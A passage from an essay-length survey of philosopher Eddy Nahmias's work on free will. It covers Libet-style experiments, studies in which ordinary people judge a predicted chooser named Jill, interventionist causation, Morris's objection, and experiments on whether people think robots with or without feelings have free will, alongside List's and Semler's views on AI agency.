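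In his Scientific American essay *Why We Have Free Will*, Nahmias (2015) concentrates on (b). Libet's participants had consciously agreed beforehand to flex their wrists, and that plan presumably influenced the later unconscious activity. A prediction that is right 60 per cent of the time may reflect a slight bias towards one option rather than a settled decision. And brain activity can't in general settle our choices four seconds ahead, he says, or we would all have died in car crashes. This last point shows that people can still change course after the early activity, but it doesn't show that consciousness causes the change, since a driver may brake before thinking about anything.

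His most important objection is that both experiments studied arbitrary choices. The participants had no reason to flex now instead of a second later, or to add instead of subtract, so they had nothing to deliberate about. Results from such choices may not hold for someone deciding which job to take.

Nahmias also offers evidence that conscious thought affects behaviour. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues found that dieters who formed a specific intention to ignore thoughts of tempting food ate less of it than dieters who had only set a goal of losing weight. Roy Baumeister's group found that conscious reasoning improves performance on logical tasks and helps people override impulses. Nahmias adds that, because the brain uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, evolution should have eliminated complex conscious thought if it did nothing. This argument is weaker than the experiments,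 because the figure is for the whole brain and does not show how much energy conscious thought uses.

Researchers still disagree about the Libet evidence. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, a recent paper, repeats the claim that brain imaging can predict decisions several seconds before people are aware of them. Other work has moved closer to Nahmias's position, including two papers listed in *Peer-Reviewed Articles*, the publication list of a research consortium on free will. In a 2024 paper, Jake Gavenas and colleagues examined how slow build-ups of activity can emerge from spontaneous fluctuations in simulated neural networks. If the readiness potential arises this way, its start need not mark a decision. In a 2019 experiment, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones about donations to charity,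 and found the usual readiness potential only before the arbitrary choices.

### A scanner that predicts every decision

Willusionists could reply that better scanners will close these gaps. Harris imagines a device that reports what you will think and do before you know it yourself, and says it would expose the feeling of freedom as an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter tested whether ordinary people agree.

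Their participants, students at Georgia State, read about a woman named Jill who wears a lightweight scanning cap for a month. From her brain activity, neuroscientists predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it, including her votes for president and governor and her attempts to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. In one version, the story says that the scientists can't alter her brain activity. Nahmias and Thompson report the results for this version, which 147 students completed. After excluding those who failed the checks, they analysed the answers of 122:

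- 80 per cent said that such technology was possible;
- 91 per cent agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90 per cent that she was responsible for her vote;
- 12 per cent agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed;
- 21 per cent agreed that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did.

Another 166 people read a version in which the scientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When the scientists changed her vote, 80 per cent said she lacked free will and 74 per cent said she was not responsible. Even when they left her vote alone, the share who called her free fell to 74 per cent. So whether participants called Jill free depended on what the story said.

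The pattern was similar when the story stressed that the mind is physical and when mind readers replaced brain scanners, according to the abstract of *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), the journal article on these experiments. Nahmias concludes that most people are "theory-lite", by which he means they are sure they make choices but have no firm view about what minds are made of.

These results seem to conflict with his earlier finding that few readers granted free will to the Ertans when the story traced their decisions to brain chemistry. Nahmias and Thompson explain the difference by "causal competition", the idea that people do not hold a person responsible when they think something other than her reasons fully causes her behaviour. Readers are likely to think this when a story describes chemical reactions and never mentions reasons, whereas Jill's scanner seems to be reading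 her reasons.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that participants did not accept the story. They gave the original text to American adults online and analysed 102 sets of answers. Of those who read the prediction version, 94 per cent said Jill chose freely. But 69 per cent of these also said she could have voted for someone else after the predictive brain activity, and 84 per cent said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. Rose and colleagues conclude that people read their own belief in undetermined choice into the story.

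Nahmias could again read "could have" as conditional: Jill would have changed her mind if she had thought of a new reason, and the scanner would have predicted that too. This reading fits many of the answers about changing her mind, but it is less convincing for the 69 per cent, because their question held fixed the brain activity that had already occurred. The high figures for free will are therefore solid, but they may not show that most people see perfect prediction as compatible with free will.

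Nahmias doubts that the scanner could exist, because no computer could simulate a brain faster than the brain works. In a 2022 paper he co-wrote (abstract on PhilPeople), he argues that determinism does not imply that perfect prediction is possible in a world with laws like ours.

### Causes as things that make a difference

The dispute with willusionists depends on what it takes for a conscious decision to cause an action. Nahmias told Amaya that the best theory of causation is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory. It holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, without interfering with the second in any other way, would change the second. If a new argument about taxes would have changed Jill's vote by changing her reasons, then her reasons are a cause of her vote. They remain a cause even if brain states realize them and earlier events produced them.

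Nahmias uses this theory against manipulation arguments for incompatibilism. These arguments describe a person who is not responsible for an action because neuroscientists secretly manipulated her into it, then claim that determinism is no different in any relevant way. *Defeating Manipulation Arguments* (2017), another paper he co-wrote, answers that interventionism reveals a difference. When scientists control Jill's vote, for example, changing their intentions changes her vote, and her own reasons make little difference. In an ordinary deterministic universe, no outside factor controls her vote in that way.

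The distant past also counts as a cause under Woodward's test, since a different Big Bang would have led to different votes. So Nahmias needs a way to rank causes as well as identify them. One option is to rank them by how stable their connection to the effect is. Jill's reasons would lead to the same vote under many changes in her surroundings, but the link between a remote event and her vote would break if almost anything in between were different. An incompatibilist can accept this ranking and still insist that a person is not responsible for her reasons if she was not their ultimate source.

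Interventionism also leaves open whether consciousness itself matters. If neuronaturalism is true, nobody can alter a conscious intention without altering the brain state that realizes it, so an experiment that changes both can't show that the conscious aspect made the difference.

### Morris's objection

Stephen Morris, who had helped run the first surveys, thinks that Nahmias's confidence about conscious thought is unjustified. Morris criticizes Nahmias's 2002 review of *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, in which the psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that the experience of willing an action does not cause it. Morris defends what he calls the Libet-Wegner thesis, that people's specific actions result from unconscious processes and not from the conscious willing they experience just before acting.

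In the review, Nahmias suggested three ways in which conscious will might still matter. It might form general plans, veto actions that the brain has begun to prepare, or directly cause actions in normal life, even if it does not in the unusual cases that Wegner collected. Morris replies that Libet told his participants in advance to veto a planned movement, so the early brain activity may have been preparation for holding back. Morris also argues that scientists routinely generalize from artificial laboratory cases to normal life, and that Nahmias offered only the intuition that this case is different.

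Morris argues that the power to make effective plans is not enough for free will. He imagines two men in parallel worlds who consciously form the same plan to rob a bank. Outside the bank, unconscious brain activity makes one go in and the other go home. Neither seems to have acted freely. Nahmias himself had written that free will requires conscious control over some actions "as we perform them".

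*Why We Have Free Will* does not mention Morris, but its evidence partly answers him. Gollwitzer's dieters show that forming a specific plan changes later behaviour, which goes beyond intuition. They do not show that conscious willing causes an action at the moment of acting, which is what the Libet-Wegner thesis denies. Nahmias could also agree that neither robber is free, because their reasons had no influence at the decisive moment, but ask for evidence that real robberies happen this way. Libet's experiments on wrist movements don't provide it. Morris allows that future experiments could vindicate Nahmias.

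### Public essays and the threat from social psychology

In 2011, Nahmias made his case to a wide audience in a New York Times essay, *Is Neuroscience the Death of Free Will?* In the opening, reproduced in Arora's *Eddy Nahmias on Free Will*, he argued that many neuroscientists start from a flawed notion of free will, and that with a better one their research can help explain how free will works. He also warned that telling people free will is an illusion can lead them to cheat more and help others less. That warning has not held up well. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) weakened people's belief in free will and found no such effect on their moral behaviour.

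The Scientific American essay followed in January 2015, and a month later he wrote about punishment for The Neuroethics Blog. In *Obama's BRAIN and Free Will*, he agrees with many willusionists that the American legal system is too retributive and that people should stop assuming the poor deserve their misfortunes. But he worries that denying free will encourages people to see offenders as mechanisms in need of repair, and so makes it easier to justify manipulating their brains. He told Faccini (2023), in *Are we always free to choose?*, that punishment should communicate to wrongdoers that they need to apologize and change their behaviour.

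In these essays and interviews he concedes that people have less free will than they tend to think. He is worried less by evidence from brain scans than by evidence from social psychology, which had already concerned him in his dissertation. He told Marshall that this research should make us "tone down" how much we hold people responsible for their actions and their situation in life. By 2023 he was calling unconscious pressure from authority and social groups the most significant threat to free will, and suggesting that cognitive behavioural therapy, and perhaps drugs, could help people act more in line with their conscious goals.

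This concession follows from his theory that free will consists of capacities people have to different degrees, because psychologists can then discover that people have less of these capacities than they supposed. Nahmias told Amaya that the science needed to measure this control has only just begun.

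## Experiments on when people say robots have free will

Nahmias argues that people have free will because they can imagine options, choose among them and control what they do. A machine might one day do all of this without feeling anything, and it is unclear from his account whether that machine would have free will. Nahmias took up the question after the philosopher Joshua Shepherd found that most people say such a machine would not.

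### Sal and the wallet

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2014), Shepherd described future machines that have computers for brains but look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet behind in a coffee shop. Sal steals the wallet in some versions of the story and returns it in others. About half of the 179 participants read that machines like Sal actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. The others read that the machines do none of these things.

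On a six-point scale, agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious one. Whether he stole the wallet or returned it made no difference. Ratings of his moral responsibility, his control and how much blame or praise he deserved followed the same pattern. Nearly three quarters of those who read about the non-conscious Sal agreed that such a machine makes sense, so most of them were not simply rejecting the story.

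Another of Shepherd's experiments suggests that consciousness matters more to people's judgments of free will than whether an action is in character. In the experiment, Jim punches a man in a bar. When he used a hand that he could consciously control, free will ratings averaged 5.80 if he was a violent man and 5.37 if he was a pacifist. When he used a hand that he could not consciously control, they fell to 2.91 and 2.14. Shepherd concedes that some participants may have thought that the hand threw the punch and Jim did nothing. The result is still awkward for "deep self" theories, according to which people act freely when their actions express what they most value. Proponents of these theories usually say little about consciousness.

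Sal's story combined pain, emotion, colour vision and conscious deliberation, so the answers do not show which of these mattered. Shepherd left that to later experiments. He also challenged philosophers to explain why free will requires consciousness or to justify abandoning the idea that it does.

### Why feeling might matter

Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as pain, emotion and the experience of colour. Philosophers distinguish it from access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. A robot with its hand caught in a car door might register the damage, report it and protect the hand without feeling pain. It would then have access consciousness of the damage but no phenomenal consciousness.

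Many theories of free will seem to need only access consciousness. Neil Levy, for example, argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong, but he means that they can use those facts in their thinking. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall think that this leaves something out. They made their case in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, which Feltz, Missal and Sims edited (2020). Their argument has three premises:

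1. An agent has free will only if things can matter to it.
2. Nothing can matter to an agent that cannot feel good or bad about how its choices turn out.
3. Feeling good or bad requires phenomenal consciousness.
4. So free will requires phenomenal consciousness.

They add that moral decisions usually involve other people, so an agent who makes such decisions also needs emotions such as guilt, shame, pride and gratitude, which they call Strawsonian after P. F. Strawson.

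The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall draw on Chandra Sripada, who holds that people are responsible for actions that express what they care about. Sripada treats a care as a basic motive that many other desires serve, and adds that it comes with characteristic emotions. Someone who cares about children in Sudan is prone to sadness and despair when things go badly for them. But an unfeeling robot could also have basic motives, pursue them and resist changes to them. Nahmias and his co-authors reply that such a robot would feel no satisfaction or suffering, and so would not really care. They offer this as an intuition, and their experiments tested whether other people's judgments about robots fit it.

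### Robots compared with humans

In the first study, Georgia State undergraduates read about humanoid robots much like Sal, and the researchers analysed 324 sets of answers. One group read that the robots learn from experience, such as by picking up languages from people they talk to. A second group read that programmers had given the robots everything they need in advance, including every language. Both versions then described robots in everyday situations: Taylor yells when a car door slams on Taylor's hand, Kelly frees a dog's paw from a grate, and Ryan hesitates between two breakfast cereals. A third group read about humans doing the same things.

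Participants rated statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers combined the ratings into scores for free will, moral responsibility, basic emotions such as fear and happiness, Strawsonian emotions, conscious sensations, reasoning, and understanding of other minds. The robots scored lower than the humans on all seven, although they behaved identically to the humans. The gap was widest for basic emotions, where it accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the answers (t = −20.00, with 322 degrees of freedom). For free will it accounted for about 33 per cent (t = −12.62).

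It made no detectable difference whether the robots learned or came with everything built in, although one might expect people to give a robot more credit for what it had learned. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggest that participants may think of all robots as fully programmed, and that a few sentences are too little to change that view.

The robots' scores averaged near the middle of the scale. Participants who thought the robots had conscious experiences gave them higher ratings on all seven scores than those who didn't. But participants weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, and someone who rates robots generously on one question may do so on all of them. The second study therefore randomly assigned people to different descriptions of the robots' experience.

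### Robots with and without feelings

The second study analysed answers from 278 students at the same university. All read that the robots can behave just like humans. One group also read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions. The other read that the robots process information in ways that make them merely appear to do so. Neither version mentioned conscious deliberation, which removes one possible explanation of Shepherd's result.

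Students attributed more free will to robots described as conscious, but a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in twenty even if the description made no difference (F = 3.89, p = .05). Ratings of moral responsibility did not differ reliably (F = .80), and neither did ratings of reasoning or of understanding other minds. The description did affect ratings of both kinds of emotion and of conscious sensations.

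The free will effect is also much smaller than Shepherd's. Whether Sal was conscious accounted for about 34 per cent of the variation in Shepherd's free will ratings, compared with about 1.4 per cent here. The studies differed in several ways, including who took part and whether they judged a particular act, so it is hard to say why. Many of Shepherd's participants may have been reacting to the claim that the non-conscious Sal does not consciously deliberate. Or the students in this study may not have fully accepted what they read. One group read that the robots see colours and feel pain, and the other that they only appear to, yet the groups' average ratings of conscious sensation differed by just 0.91 points on a seven-point scale. In studies of determinism, too, some participants do not take in the story.

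Nahmias, Allen and Loveall then used mediation analysis, the method Murray and Nahmias had used for bypassing, to ask what linked the description to the free will ratings. Reading that the robots were conscious raised the free will score by 0.31 points. The analysis divides this total into indirect routes through the other ratings and a direct remainder. To find the size of each indirect route, one multiplies the change that the description made to a rating by the change in the free will score that went with each extra point on that rating:

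| Rating | Change due to the description | Change in free will per point | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawsonian emotions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Conscious sensations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The three routes add up to 0.30, which differs from the total of 0.31 because of rounding. The direct effect was only 0.0034. Strawsonian emotions account for about half of the total and basic emotions for more than a third.

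The figures for sensations are the best evidence for the caring proposal. The description changed ratings of sensation more than any other ratings, but these had almost no connection with free will once the analysis took emotions into account. Feeling guilt, pride or fear seems to do more to make a robot appear free than seeing colours or smelling food, which apparently does little.

### What the mediation analysis cannot show

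Nahmias, Allen and Loveall call this full mediation, meaning that emotions explain the whole effect. Their data don't support so strong a claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −.26 to .26, so the direct effect could be almost as large as the total effect. The total effect also only just reached significance, so there may have been little for emotions to explain.

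The researchers also measured beliefs about the robots' emotions without varying them separately. Every student who read that the robots have emotions also read that they feel pain and see colours. The researchers assigned the stories at random, but each student then judged for herself how much guilt or pride to attribute to the robots. She might have decided first that a robot was free and then inferred that it could feel guilty.

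Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, found evidence that people's beliefs about how a machine makes decisions can affect their beliefs about whether it feels anything. Their participants read about a humanoid machine whose internal workings were either deterministic or indeterministic. Agreement that it was probably conscious averaged 2.54 out of 7 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. When the question left out conscious decisions and mentioned only seeing colours and experiencing emotions, the averages were 2.71 and 3.98.

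The analysis also provides little evidence about reasoning, because Nahmias, Allen and Loveall included only ratings that the description had changed, and reasoning was not among them. They tentatively conclude that people consider emotions more than the capacity to deliberate. To test that, they would have to vary how well the robots reason as well as what they feel. They still accept that reasoning and imagination are crucial for free will, so the proposal adds to Nahmias's earlier account rather than replacing it.

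The study did not score caring separately. Its Strawsonian score combined two statements about caring with seven about emotions such as shame and admiration, so the results don't distinguish the idea that free agents must care from the idea that they must have social emotions. All the participants were students at one university, with an average age of about 20, so other groups might answer differently.

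### Aliens, animals and responsibility without free will

Nahmias described further experiments in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (2019), a post for The Neuroethics Blog. The post opens with a Japanese care robot held responsible for agreeing to a patient's request for a lethal dose of drugs, according to *Feeling free*, a commentary from Conscious Entities. Nahmias had invented the case, and the post appeared on 1 April.

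The experiments used stories about robots and aliens, which varied in whether these beings had conscious sensations, conscious emotions, or language and intelligence. Nahmias reports that people's judgments about free will generally followed their judgments about conscious emotions more closely than their judgments about sensations or intelligence. People were also more willing to attribute free will to aliens than to robots, and they rated dolphins and dogs nearly as high as adult humans.

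The animal results fit the caring proposal well, since few people think dogs reason like adults but most think they have feelings. The gap between aliens and robots is harder to interpret. People may doubt that a robot has emotions whatever they read in the story, which would be consistent with the proposal. Or they may think free will requires a living body, in which case emotion is only part of the explanation. Nahmias says many people seem to think a biological body is important.

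Conscious Entities suggests another explanation, that people regard a choice as freer when nobody could calculate the right answer. Choosing a lover, for example, seems freer than choosing an insurance policy. People may see an unfeeling robot as a machine that calculates everything, and this would lower its free will ratings even if caring had no effect on them.

Nahmias also reports that people may hold intelligent, non-conscious robots and aliens responsible even when they are reluctant to call them free. If ordinary speakers separate free will from responsibility, his definition, which ties the two together, does not quite match what they mean by "free will". He acknowledges that philosophers who define free will this way may be creating a technical term.

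The evidence that people separate free will from responsibility is mixed. In the second robot study, consciousness had a significant effect on free will ratings but not on responsibility ratings, and the free will result only just passed the threshold for significance. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall do not report a test of whether the two effects differed from each other. In Shepherd's study, which found a much larger effect, responsibility ratings fell along with free will ratings. In a 2019 abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues predicted that people's judgments of a robot's responsibility would depend partly on how much free will it seemed to have.

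Conscious Entities proposes that people may confuse being to blame for something with having caused it. That could explain why they call an unfeeling robot "responsible", but the responsibility score in the robot chapter also included answers about whether a robot deserves blame, punishment and reward. Saying that a robot deserves punishment means more than saying it caused harm.

### Can an agent be free without feeling anything?

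Even if most people link free will to emotion, they could be wrong. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He requires that an agent act on something like beliefs and goals, that it have alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. The last requirement resembles the interventionist view of causes that Nahmias uses against the willusionists.

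To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether people can explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat and a chess computer fail because a mechanical explanation is simpler and just as good. A more complex AI system may pass, even if its program is fully deterministic, because its goals can leave several actions open when people describe it in terms of goals and choices. The test does not consider what the system feels.

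List and Nahmias disagree less than they seem to, because List uses "free will" for something more modest. He thinks that many animals have it and that it is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity to think about morality. But Nahmias defines free will in terms of responsibility, so the two could agree about all of a robot's capacities and still disagree about whether to call it free. Their remaining disagreement is about whether an agent that cannot feel could deserve blame.

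Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a robot could be a moral agent without being conscious. Semler imagines a robot that acts for reasons, has moral concepts, responds to moral considerations and understands why some actions are wrong, but has no phenomenal consciousness. If the robot harms someone, it can explain why it acted wrongly and offer compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible.

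Semler considers an objection close to the caring proposal, that an unfeeling robot could not care about morality and so could not act for moral reasons. Semler replies that such a robot could still want other people to be well off and act on that desire. Humans, too, sometimes do the right thing without expecting to feel better for it. This is a good answer to the claim that moral motivation requires feeling, but it does not refute Nahmias's second premise, because he can grant that the robot has goals and still deny that anything matters to it. Semler accepts that philosophers who consider emotions central to responsibility will not be persuaded.

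The answer may depend on which part of responsibility is at issue. Semler allows that praise meant to make an agent happy would be out of place for one that cannot feel. The same goes for punishment meant to make a wrongdoer suffer. Nahmias's premise is plausible in these cases, since it is hard to see how an agent could deserve a penalty that it cannot mind. But he has also said that punishment should bring wrongdoers to apologize and change their behaviour, and Semler's robot could do both. To deny that the robot is responsible in this sense, Nahmias would have to say that an apology without felt remorse is not enough.

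### Existing AI systems

Nahmias's fictional robots are indistinguishable from people unless someone looks inside them, and readers are often told whether the robots are conscious. Nobody can settle this so easily for a real system. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that the most advanced AI systems might be as richly conscious as humans within five to thirty years, and that experts do not know. If free will requires feeling, it is also uncertain whether AI systems have free will. Philosophers who share List's approach avoid this problem. In a study reported by ScienceBlog, Frank Martela concludes that today's AI systems already have a form of free will, without making any claim about whether they are conscious.

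The public seems more sceptical. List cites a 2024 study by Astobiza as suggesting that people broadly do not believe that machines have free will. One possible explanation, based on the caring proposal, is that people do not think existing machines can feel. Nahmias's own publications on machines do not test this. The robot experiments are about imaginary beings, and the GPT-4 study that he co-wrote is about how people rate a language model's moral answers. It is therefore unclear whether people who came to believe that a language model had emotions would also call it free.
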